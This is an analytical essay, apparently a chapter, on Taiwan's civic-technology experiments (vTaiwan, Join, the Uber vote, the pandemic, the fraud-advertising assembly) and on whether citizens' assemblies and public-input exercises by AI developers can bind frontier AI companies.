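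World's founders have said that it could eventually enable global democratic processes and help distribute an income funded by AI. By the time of the Bavarian ruling, World claimed more than 20 million app users. Altman, a co-founder, has an interest in this register, which might one day be used to determine who can vote on how to govern companies like OpenAI, which he runs.

Local registers avoid this concentration but cover fewer decisions. A town can check its 1,000 residents against its own records, and neighbouring towns can use a different system. For a vote on a danger that crosses borders, someone would have to combine thousands of registers, including those of governments that have added fake citizens or removed their critics.

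## Taiwan's record from 2014 to 2026

Taiwan has produced more case studies of Polis in national lawmaking than any other country, according to *vTaiwan*, a page by the software's developers, the Computational Democracy Project. The country has also opened government data to volunteer programmers and put a question of internet regulation to a citizens' assembly. Much of the published evidence comes from people who built or ran these tools, including Tang, and their accounts do not always match the transcripts, laws and polls.

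### The Sunflower occupation and g0v

In 2013 the government of President Ma Ying-jeou signed an agreement with Beijing to open up trade in services. The chair of a parliamentary committee declared that the agreement would pass without review, and in March 2014 students and other citizens occupied the legislature in what became known as the Sunflower movement. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung counts hundreds of occupiers. In a keynote speech at MIT, Tang (2026) put the number at half a million, which must include the crowds in the streets outside.

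About 20 civil society groups agreed on a common set of demands, which Tang considers rare for an occupation. The speaker of parliament, Wang Jin-pyng, then promised that the parties would not negotiate over the agreement until there was a law for supervising such deals. In her keynote, Tang incorrectly said he had told the crowd that its version had passed. The movement stopped the agreement, which parliament never ratified, but the supervision law stalled and the movement's own proposals were not enacted.

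The ruling Kuomintang (KMT) lost heavily in local elections in November 2014. The Korean news site Pressian argues that after this defeat the party could no longer ignore civil society. If so, the kind of mobilisation that Acemoglu considers the source of liberty led the government to take an interest in new forms of consultation, and the software came later.

Members of g0v had helped keep the occupiers online and built a tool that showed people how the trade agreement might affect them. Volunteers built vTaiwan after a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, came to one of the group's hackathons in December 2014 and asked for help building a platform for "rational discussion and deliberation" of national policy, according to Participedia.

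### How an opinion reached a ministry

The process has four stages, which g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* calls proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. Volunteers and officials first define a question. They then collect views online, often through Polis, and hold a public meeting of officials and interested parties. Finally, the responsible ministry drafts a bill or regulation, or explains why it will not.

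Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that the government can decline to discuss an issue on vTaiwan. The Computational Democracy Project describes participation by the relevant officials as mandatory, but the government can still reject the conclusions of a discussion. According to Pressian, an attempt in 2019 to hold the government to vTaiwan's conclusions failed.

Join, the government's own platform, works more like a petition site. Any legal resident can post a proposal. If 5,000 people support it, the relevant agencies must discuss it and give a reasoned reply, but they can still reject it. By June 2022 people had made 13,853 proposals, of which 289, or about 2%, had reached the threshold.

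One successful petition concerned menstrual cups, which Taiwan had banned for several years. A group of businesswomen gathered 6,100 supporters in two weeks. They compared the rules in other countries and questioned why the cups counted as medical devices. The authorities approved their proposal in March 2017. Since 2017, each ministry has had participation officers, civil servants who help petitioners and arrange meetings.

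Join guarantees an answer but leaves little room for deliberation, because supporters mostly just sign. vTaiwan offers more discussion and no guarantee.

Supporters often say that 80% of vTaiwan's cases led to action. By February 2018, g0v counted 26 cases, 80% of which had led to "some decisive government action". *Plurality*, as excerpted by Kramer in *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*, gives 28 cases by 2024, with 80% leading to legislative action. The later count adds only two cases in six years but makes a stronger claim, since a government can act without passing a law. Pressian reports that the government withdrew all pending bills when power changed hands in 2016, so bills agreed through vTaiwan never passed.

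Ministries could also keep out disputes they did not want to discuss, and the organisers preferred issues whose stakeholders were mostly online. Because the cases were not a random sample, a high success rate among them is weak evidence of how the process would handle harder ones.

### The Uber vote of 2015

Uber registered in Taiwan in 2013 as a data-processing and payments business, according to an investigation report (*調查報告*) by the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog. The company then recruited people without professional licences to carry passengers in their own cars, which the transport ministry called an illegal taxi service.

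Polis collected opinions from 17 July to 15 August 2015. Published counts of participants range from about 900 to more than 4,500. *Sorting a Public?*, by Moats and Tseng, gives the most precise figures. It uses the platform's daily data and reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. The average participant voted on about 27 statements, or 14% of the total.

*How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, Nishio's translated notes on Tang's own account, reports that participants initially formed four groups, which soon merged into two. In one, 75% wanted Taipei's government to cancel Uber's company registration. In the other, 77% preferred Uber even when plenty of taxis were available. Participants then tried out statements that might appeal to both groups. Eventually, 95% of all participants agreed that the government should use the opportunity to improve the taxi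 industry and its quality controls.

Moats and Tseng question whether there were two camps. The map of votes shows one broad spectrum, which the algorithm split in two, and the statements suggest more varied positions and more potential for dialogue.

Uber published its own analysis of the vote. Among people who had used the service, 81% agreed with one statement about safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. The company concluded that it had to explain its safety features better. But non-users might equally have avoided Uber because they already distrusted it.

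### The broadcast meeting

On 27 August 2015 the parties met for about two hours and broadcast the discussion online. The transcript on archive.tw (2015) lists officials from the transport, finance and economic ministries, academics, Uber's managers and lawyer, the company Taiwan Taxi and the chairman of a Taipei taxi association. No one introduced themselves as an Uber driver. The moderator presented six joint recommendations from the vote and conceded that some contradicted each other. One was that regulation should be fair and not protect vested interests, and another was that Uber should pay tax in a way that convinced the public.

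Each side found support for its own position in them. The transport ministry's representative argued that the rules other countries were adopting already existed in Taiwan's taxi law. He also said that Taiwan had too many taxis and that their drivers earned little more than NT$20,000 a month, so part-time competitors would hurt people who were already poor. Uber's managers then said that 80–90% of participants wanted new regulations, which would let private drivers share idle cars. Agreement that regulation should be fair had not settled whether Uber was a taxi company.

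The meeting narrowed the dispute. Uber's side said the requirement for drivers to buy new cars was a bigger obstacle than professional licences and police checks. Taiwan Taxi said it could match Uber's service if the law let it charge more than the meter. The taxi association's chairman complained about Uber's 20% commission but offered to supply the company with vehicles.

Under public questioning, Uber's representatives also could not say which company provided the NT$20 million of extra insurance cover that Uber had advertised. One participant asked repeatedly, and the representatives promised to send the policy to the minister's office afterwards.

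In a later account, Tang described commitments from all sides and said the minister of transport agreed to a new class of taxi. The transcript contains no such promise. The minister present was Tsai, who had no transport portfolio. She ended by asking Uber to disclose its Taiwanese income and accept responsibility for disputes. The moderator described the event as "stage zero". The transport ministry may have made its commitment later, but the broadcast meeting did not produce a settlement.

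The size of the audience is also uncertain. The moderator thanked nearly 200 people watching online, while Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* attributes a figure of 1,875 to Tang. The lower figure may be the number of viewers at a single moment, and the higher one the total who connected.

### Withdrawal, return and a second fight

Uber kept using unlicensed drivers for almost 18 months after the meeting. In November 2016 the transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove its apps, and Uber protested in an open letter (Fortune, 2016). In December the legislature raised the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million (Taipei Times, 2016).

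That worked after persuasion had failed. Uber stopped its service on 10 February 2017, and its drivers surrounded the transport ministry in protest. Uber returned on 13 April in partnership with licensed rental-car companies (Toh, 2017, *Uber Is Back in Taiwan After a Two-Month Suspension*).

In late December 2016 the government opened another way into the market by launching the "multipurpose taxi". These taxis do not have to be yellow, and passengers mainly hail them through an app. Drivers need a commercial licence.

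The rental-car arrangement lasted until 2019, when the ministry drafted what the press called the "Uber clause", which would require rental cars with drivers to charge by the hour or day and return to the garage after each trip. About 5,000 Uber drivers protested in Taipei that April. An opinion piece in Taipei Times (2019) argued that the clause's unstated purpose was to protect established taxi fleets, which the 2015 participants had said regulation should not do. Uber (2019) complained that the ministry had ignored 7,000 public comments. The rule took effect on 6 June, with a grace period for drivers to qualify as multipurpose taxi drivers.

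According to Tang, Uber is now a registered taxi fleet, ordinary taxis can charge more at busy times, and villagers can form co-operatives that take paying passengers under the same law. These arrangements resemble what the participants asked for in 2015, including licensed drivers and better taxis. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2019) interviewed Taiwanese drivers who had worked under three phases of regulation. The drivers felt that regulation made their work legitimate, but it also restricted their access to the platforms and changed the nature of the job.

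Moats and Tseng credit the vTaiwan consensus with shaping several revised rules. It is hard to know how different the rules would have been without it, since the ministry wanted licensed drivers before the vote began and the taxi industry was pressing for them too. The vote helped with agreement, one of the four tests of coordination capacity. Compliance came from heavy fines, and more than four years passed before Uber's drivers had to become taxi drivers.

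### The pandemic

Tang's best-known examples come from the first months of COVID-19. When masks ran short in early 2020, volunteers built maps of where people could buy them. The government published data on pharmacies' stocks, and programmers used the data to build many maps and apps. People could also check suspicious messages with Cofacts, a g0v project in which volunteers answer rumours. *Plurality* cites research finding that Cofacts typically responds faster than professional fact-checkers and is just as accurate.

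Taiwan recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in 2020. Tang fairly calls civic technology "part of the story", but the other parts were larger. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, Taiwan had built a system to put a single command centre in charge during an epidemic. The government activated the centre on 20 January 2020, before Taiwan's first confirmed case. Under the Communicable Disease Control Act, the centre could direct ministries and local governments and requisition supplies. A special law passed in February let its commander take whatever measures he considered necessary to control the disease.

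The government used these powers to bar travellers from Wuhan in January and almost all foreigners by 19 March. Arrivals had to quarantine for 14 days while the authorities tracked their phones, and those who broke quarantine risked fines of up to NT$1 million. The government also banned mask exports, took over the output of mask factories and rationed masks through health insurance cards.

The maps depended on the rationing scheme for their stock data. They helped people find masks without a wasted journey, and probably reduced panic. They could not keep infected travellers out, and border controls and quarantine explain the low number of deaths more directly. Vietnam, a one-party state with about four times Taiwan's population, officially recorded 35 deaths in 2020 without a comparable movement of civic hackers. This rough comparison suggests that early, strict control could keep deaths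 low without Taiwan's tools.

Later events support the same conclusion. In May 2021 the virus got past the border when few people had been vaccinated. Taiwan still had its volunteers and open data, but by the end of that year it had recorded about 850 deaths, and the Omicron wave of 2022 killed many thousands.

Tang also says that Taiwan traced contacts without sacrificing privacy. The text-message system introduced in 2021 did let people check in at shops without giving the shops their details. But in June of that year, a judge revealed that police had tried to use the system's records to find a criminal suspect. When a government promises privacy in an emergency, the law needs to prevent the data from being used for other purposes.

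Taiwan responded to a fast-moving danger by combining open cooperation with a temporary command centre that could compel people. This is compatible with Plurality, since courts and voters could still restrain the centre, but it is not evidence that voluntary tools can replace such an authority.

### The rise in trust

Tang often says that approval of the government was 9% in 2014 and over 70% at the start of the pandemic. In *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Graham's transcript of an interview on *The Solve Effect*, the host recasts this as a rise in trust that Tang herself brought about.

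The lower figure matches a September 2013 poll by the broadcaster ERA, about six months before the occupation, in which 9.2% of respondents were satisfied with President Ma. The higher figure matches spring 2020 polls on his successor, Tsai Ing-wen. Some accounts instead give 91%, which may come from a March 2020 TVBS poll about the health minister, Chen Shih-chung, who led the command centre and gave its daily briefings.

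These polls measured opinions of individual politicians. Someone can disapprove of a president and still trust the courts or the health service, and Tang exaggerates when she says in her keynote that 20 million people opposed almost anything Ma said. The comparison is also between an unpopular president from one party and a newly re-elected president from another who faced an emergency in early 2020, when leaders in many countries gained support.

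The years in between fit the claim less well. After her party's defeat in the local elections of November 2018, only about a quarter of respondents to Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation polls approved of Tsai. By then Tang had been a minister for two years, and both Join and vTaiwan were running. Tsai's approval recovered before and during the first wave, then fell below half in May 2021 as infections spread, although the tools had stayed in place throughout.

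The tools may still have affected trust. To detect an effect, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare participants with similar people who did not take part.

### The assembly on fraudulent advertising

The citizens' assembly of March 2024 is better evidence because it led directly to a law. While its 447 members talked at online tables, an AI system summarised ideas, prompted quiet people to speak and helped identify points of rough consensus.

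Tang gives three of their proposals:

- Platforms should label an advertisement as a probable scam until somebody puts a verified signature to it.
- A platform that shows someone an unsigned advertisement should repay what that person loses to the fraud.
- If a foreign platform ignores the rules, Taiwan should slow its traffic by a further 1% for each day that it does so.

In the final vote, 85% supported the package, and Tang says the other 15% could live with it. She had promised in advance to present to parliament anything that reached rough consensus. That promise depended on her word as minister, and vTaiwan has never had a standing guarantee of this kind.

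The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July 2024. Among other things, the act requires large platforms to verify and disclose who is paying for an advertisement. The speed is impressive because no party had a majority, and the parties were also fighting at the time, sometimes physically, over the powers of parliament. But opposition legislators had little to gain by defending fraudsters, so the law might have passed without the assembly. The assembly probably contributed most by showing that the public would accept strict rules for platforms in a country that values its free internet.

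Tang says deepfake advertisements fell by more than 94% during 2025, but her keynote gives no source for the figure. In the interview she applies it to deepfake scams, which may have fallen less, because fraudsters who can no longer advertise on Facebook may move to private messages or the telephone. The number of advertisements also does not measure how much money people lost.

Her explanation for the fall is plausible. She says that Facebook had earned more from scam advertisements than from ordinary ones, and that its software learned to filter out the scams once the company had to share the losses. The government has also enforced the law. Focus Taiwan reported in June 2025 that the government had fined Meta NT$15 million, about half a million US dollars, for lack of transparency about advertisers. Citizens helped to decide the rules, and the state could make some of the world's largest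 companies obey them because those companies wanted to keep doing business in Taiwan.

### Party conflict and the issues left out

The same political system could not resolve its main dispute. In January 2024 the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) kept the presidency under Lai Ching-te but lost its majority in parliament. The Kuomintang (KMT) and a smaller ally used their combined majority to expand parliament's powers of investigation, cut the budget and make it harder for the constitutional court to strike down laws. Campaigners who saw the KMT as too close to Beijing then collected enough signatures to force recall votes against 31 of its legislators. Voters rejected 24 of the recalls on 26 July 2025 and the other seven on 23 August.

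This conflict shows that methods such as vTaiwan and the assembly on advertising depend on political parties being willing to use them. Nobody tried such methods here, so the conflict does not show that they would have failed. Parties may accept consultation on ride-hailing or online fraud, where they lose little by compromising, and refuse it when their own power is at stake. Bertelsmann Stiftung notes that vTaiwan came to deal mainly with digital policy, partly because its long process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology.

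vTaiwan has also lost most of its official role. It took up fewer new issues after 2018, as Join became the usual channel for public participation. According to Pressian, it depended on a few volunteers with the skills to maintain it and struggled to find stable funding. A grant from OpenAI revived it in 2023, and its volunteers have since organised deliberations on the fraud law and on a basic law for AI, but Pressian reported in 2026 that it was no longer working with the government.

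It declined partly because it succeeded, as the state adopted many of the activists' methods and hired Tang. But a government platform is accountable to the government, and the independent platform, where people could have raised unwelcome questions, is weaker than before.

### What might travel

Several of Taiwan's advantages are hard to copy. It has 23.5 million people in a small, densely populated territory, good internet access and a large community of programmers. The threat from Beijing gives the Taiwanese a reason to cooperate, though the recall campaign showed they can also be divided over how to respond to it. Bertelsmann Stiftung quotes Tang as saying that Taiwan has "no perfect offering" for other countries.

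California is one of the larger places to try this approach. Tang helped to develop Engaged California, a state platform, with the support of Governor Gavin Newsom. It began with a consultation on wildfires after the Eaton Fire of January 2025. It then asked state employees for ideas, and Tang says that more than 1,400 of them made over 2,600 proposals, some of which led to executive action. In 2026 it turned to how AI is affecting jobs. Any resident can contribute online, and the organisers plan to choose a smaller group by lottery to deliberate.

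These numbers show that people will use the platform, but they don't yet show that it has changed a contested decision. Fewer than one in a hundred of the state's well over 200,000 employees took part in the staff exercise. Suggestions about how to run an office also provoke less opposition than rules for a powerful industry. A bill in the state legislature would make the platform permanent. If it doesn't pass, the next governor could drop the project when Newsom's term ends in January 2027, much as Taiwan's new government dropped pending bills in 2016.

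## Whether public deliberation can constrain whoever controls frontier compute

Taiwan was able to turn a citizens' assembly's proposals on fraudulent advertising into law because its parliament agreed to act and Meta wanted to keep its Taiwanese customers. The companies that control frontier compute are harder to restrain. A citizens' assembly has only the authority that others give it, and few governments have authority over the places where these companies train their models.

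Public input can bind a developer to different degrees. In a consultation, the developer listens but decides for itself. In a commitment, it promises beforehand to follow the result. A binding constraint is a limit the developer cannot lawfully or practically set aside on its own.

Suppose an assembly asks a company to delay a new model for three months, which would cost the company $500 million. If the assembly is only advisory, the company can release the model anyway. If the company had promised to comply, breaking that promise might lose it $100 million in business, so a company that cared only about money would still release the model. A law with a $50 million fine would not change this. To deter the release, the fine would have to be certain and exceed $400 million. Otherwise, a regulator would need the power to block the release.

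In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to send the proposals of the 150-member French Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect by regulation. He rejected three within days of receiving them, and the government later diluted others. The members could protest but had no way to hold him to his promise.

Readers can assess each attempt to involve the public in AI by asking who chose the question, who could ignore the public's answer and what changed as a result.

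### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, in which the company writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge which of two responses is better. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to write such a list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on that list was, to their knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public.

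The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the invitation as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used a version of Polis in which they had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

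The organisers ranked the statements by Polis's score for agreement across groups. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but criticises it for involving a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly right, because participants fell into two groups and the score multiplies the support in each. A statement equally popular in both groups therefore needed the support of about 85% of each to pass, and no statement could pass with less than about 72% in either. However, a minority too small to form its own group could still lose every vote.

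Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities.

On a standard test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories than the model trained on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people who compared their answers noticed little difference. The largest gap was on harmlessness, where the model trained on Anthropic's constitution did better by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100. Some answers also differed in character. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other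 declined to answer.

These tests did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. Participants voted without discussing the statements, and they did not say which principle should take priority when two conflicted.

The clearest effect on a commercial product came in 2024, when Anthropic said it had drawn on this research to add a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Anthropic was free to adopt one idea and leave the rest. It had also helped set the question, which covered only how a chatbot should behave. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left out organisational and governance decisions, and that their work could do harm by distracting from those decisions.

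### OpenAI's experiments with public input

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Applicants had to address policy questions from OpenAI's list. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the grants covered only model behaviour, although OpenAI recognised that democratic oversight could also benefit other matters, such as AI's economic impact.

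Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the winners. They included the team that developed the method for producing a proportional set of statements. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), another team produced guidelines that each won more than 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information. But many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, which could make a developer's plans look more popular than they are.

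In a conversation transcribed by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told Tang that the company was considering how far public deliberation could settle decisions about AI policy. OpenAI later formed a team with the narrower task of collecting public input and building it into the company's models.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. On average, people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

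The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it seems. Participants judged examples and did not review the Model Spec. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than the rules.

OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. They were least likely to adopt changes to the rules with the highest authority. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

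In January 2026 OpenAI released more of the data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, many of them written by participants. People rated each criterion from −10 (something the model should avoid) to 10. In a follow-up with 982 people, responses that scored higher on these criteria won slightly over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. The company can therefore ignore them, but outsiders can use them to measure how far a model departs from what these people wanted.

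ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Anthropic consulted outside experts in fields including law, psychology and philosophy for its 2026 constitution. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Open problems with Claude's constitution* argues that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, since it is at best a second draft and circumstances will change quickly. That is a good reason to keep amendments easy, but each one could still need an outside body's consent.

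| Exercise | Who set the question | Who could ignore the answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Anthropic | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023–24 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Ten prototypes and a new team at the company |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Some changes to the Model Spec |
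| OpenAI's published criteria, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Outsiders gained data for checking models |

All four exercises were consultations. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 research post that deciding which values AI should embody "requires societal deliberation and collective input", but none of the exercises let the public make a decision that the company had to accept.

### Information and legitimacy without power

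A developer with a large cluster of chips can start training a model without asking the public. Public deliberation can produce information about what people would accept and give legitimacy to decisions that follow their advice, but it cannot switch off the chips, withdraw investors' money or stop a release.

Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that Americans increasingly want AI regulation, but that polls indicate only broadly how they would judge particular proposals. Members of an assembly can ask what a rule would cost and change their minds. On legitimacy, Barry, Chwalisz, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* that periodic elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive or effective government, and that citizens should have a larger part in decisions about technologies like AI.

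The legitimacy of public deliberation restrains a powerful actor only if that actor loses something by defying the outcome. An elected minister may fear the voters, but a company that sells mainly to other businesses may have less to fear from an unhappy public.

The developer can also benefit from the legitimacy that public deliberation provides. Rose (2026), a visiting fellow at Georgetown who also works on AI at IBM, argues in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that public involvement would bring AI closer to society's expectations, ease anxiety and "boost adoption". A company would gain from calmer customers even if it had changed nothing important.

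The narrow scope of the developers' exercises makes this more likely. The developers asked participants how a chatbot should answer questions, but not whether the company should train a more capable model or how much evidence of safety it should need before a release. Those decisions matter more for catastrophic risk. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that finding the right role for an assembly requires separating several tasks that people group together as AI governance. Even an excellent constitution shapes the model and not the company, which can train the next model on a different constitution.

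In a September 2026 television interview, summarised in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that developers should direct compute away from AI that nobody understands and towards uses known to be safe, such as translation. She also wanted every check on AI to be open and verifiable. An assembly could endorse redirecting compute, but only the chips' owners, or a government with authority over them, could do it.

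### Routes from a recommendation to a constraint

Deliberation can gain power if someone who already has it agrees, or has a legal duty, to act on the result. There are at least seven ways this could happen:

| Route | How a recommendation would take effect | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Parliament turns it into a legal duty | Regulators and courts |
| Procurement | A public body buys only AI that meets the conditions | Officials who award and supervise contracts |
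| Licensing | A developer needs permission to train or release a model | The licensing agency |
| Liability | Courts treat it as evidence of what reasonable care requires | Injured people who sue, and judges |
| Corporate charter | An outside body gains a say over certain decisions | Directors, courts and, in the United States, state attorneys general |
| Worker pressure | Employees refuse to help break the rule | The employees themselves |
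| Chip supply | A developer that breaks the rule gets no more chips | Export-control agencies, chipmakers and cloud companies |

Legislation has the widest reach, but a Taiwanese law that can control what a company offers in Taiwan has little effect on what it trains in Texas. Domestically, parliament could give an assembly more influence by binding itself to vote on each recommendation within, say, 90 days. Legislators could still reject a recommendation, but they would have to do so publicly.

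Governments can use procurement to constrain developers without passing a new law. Tang told the AI Now Institute that a country with undeniable evidence of a foreign model's harms could keep it out of workplaces and schools until the harms stopped. A city could do the same for the schools it runs. The threat works if the customer is large enough, but a developer that earns 1% of its revenue from a government may prefer to lose the contract. Buying chips instead of services does not solve this problem. In the published text of the interview (Tang 2026, *Democratization*), Tang argues that a country with its own servers still has little power if Silicon Valley or Beijing controls the model and its governance.

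Licensing requires the developer to show that a release is safe enough, rather than requiring the government to find grounds to stop a dangerous one. An assembly could advise on how much risk the public will accept, and the agency's engineers could judge whether a model meets that standard. But the agency would need staff able to challenge the developer's evidence, and enough political support to refuse a license to one of the country's most valuable companies.

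Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm. If a model could cause $2 trillion of damage and its developer has $500 billion in assets, lawsuits could make the developer pay for at most a quarter of the damage. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no functioning court to hear the case.

A corporate charter can give outsiders authority inside the company, but OpenAI's experience shows legal authority may not be enough. In November 2023 the company's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 90% of employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can appoint directors. A citizens' assembly could in principle choose these trustees, but a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change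 the trust's powers, so this would not be a binding constraint either.

The same episode shows how much power workers have, although at OpenAI they used it to restore a chief executive. In 2018 thousands of Google employees opposed management over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and after their protests the company decided not to renew it. Employees can act only on what they know, and they lose bargaining power if AI takes over more of their work.

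Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government with influence over them can restrain developers in other countries. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022. Restrictions like these work best against a developer that needs more chips, since one that already has enough can keep using them. A handful of governments and companies also make these decisions, and most of the people AI affects cannot vote for any of them.

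### What happened in 2026

Several changes in 2026 affected how much outsiders could restrain frontier developers. They are a fair test of whether deliberation has begun to gain power by any of these routes.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge was Anthropic's own, so the company could withdraw it. Its reason for doing so resembles an assurance problem, in which no company wants to be careful unless the others are too.

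In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could greatly improve detection because they could see problems before a release. To constrain the company, they would also need the right to publish their findings or stop work, or a regulator who could act on their warnings.

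On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It would be easier to monitor than a private promise because each company has made the same commitments in public. The companies that paused training during the year also decided for themselves when to stop.

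State legislation offers a firmer basis for enforcement. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 are senate bills, so elected legislators choose the question. In an unusual use of liability, the 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. An assembly could have helped set the certification standards. Without strict oversight, though, certifiers competing for developers' business would have had a reason to be lenient.

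None of these measures is known to have come from a citizens' assembly or a similar process. Executives wrote the pledges, the president and executives agreed on the accord, and legislators introduced the bills. Public anxiety may have influenced all of them, since politicians and companies read polls, but such pressure does not let the public choose the terms.

### Whether a few hundred citizens should decide for everyone

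Even if a government promised to obey an assembly on AI, this would be undemocratic according to the philosopher Cristina Lafont's argument in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly's members resemble the population when they arrive, but hearing evidence is supposed to change their views, so by the end they may no longer resemble it. Everyone else would have to obey people they did not choose, cannot remove and may disagree with. Lafont calls this blind deference, and thinks a democracy has to persuade its citizens instead of bypassing them.

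If support for an AI rule rose from 40% to 65% among an assembly's members, most people outside the assembly would still oppose the rule. The assembly might have made the better decision, but those people would not yet have heard a reason to accept it, so they might refuse to comply with the rule.

A smaller problem is that a randomly selected assembly can differ from the population by chance. Suppose 52% of the population would support a rule after deliberating. A random assembly of 447 people, the size of Taiwan's, would still have a majority against it about one time in five. If 60% would support the rule, this would almost never happen, so an assembly's decision deserves more weight when the margin is large.

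Defenders of assemblies reply that citizens already defer to parliaments and courts. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argue for selecting citizens at random to help govern AI. The political scientist Hélène Landemore has argued elsewhere that a lottery is democratic because it gives everyone an equal chance of holding power, whereas elections favour people with money and connections. Her argument answers the complaint about equality better than the one about accountability, because voters can dismiss a legislator who ignores them but cannot do the same to assembly members, who leave once their work is done.

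A referendum can give the final decision back to the public. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended changes to the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, and about 66% of voters agreed to remove the ban in May 2018. People who had not attended the assembly could weigh its reasons before voting. The process took about 18 months from the assembly's first meeting on the subject to the vote, and a frontier developer might release several models in that time. A referendum is therefore better suited to lasting rules, such as whether developers should need a licence, than to a decision about one release.

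Lafont thinks assemblies can challenge majority opinion, warn the public about neglected issues and press officials to explain themselves. An assembly could have the power to delay a dangerous release for 60 days while parliament considers it, for example. This would leave the final decision with elected representatives but prevent the developer from making it alone.

Her objection also applies to the present arrangement. People outside a frontier developer did not choose its executives, cannot remove them and often cannot see the evidence behind their decisions. A company's board therefore has a weaker claim to decide for everyone than the 447 citizens do.

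### When the developer pays for the forum

A forum meant to restrain a developer may depend on that developer for money, evidence or software. OpenAI paid for the ten experiments in democratic input and helped choose the teams. The biographical notes to the article by Landemore and colleagues list her as an adviser to that programme. They also disclose her support from Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Andrew Sorota worked at Schmidt Futures. The UnPopulist's *Can AI Heal the Divides That Social Media Created?* identifies Saffron Huang as both a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, Anthropic's partner in the 2023 exercise. An OpenAI grant also helped revive vTaiwan.

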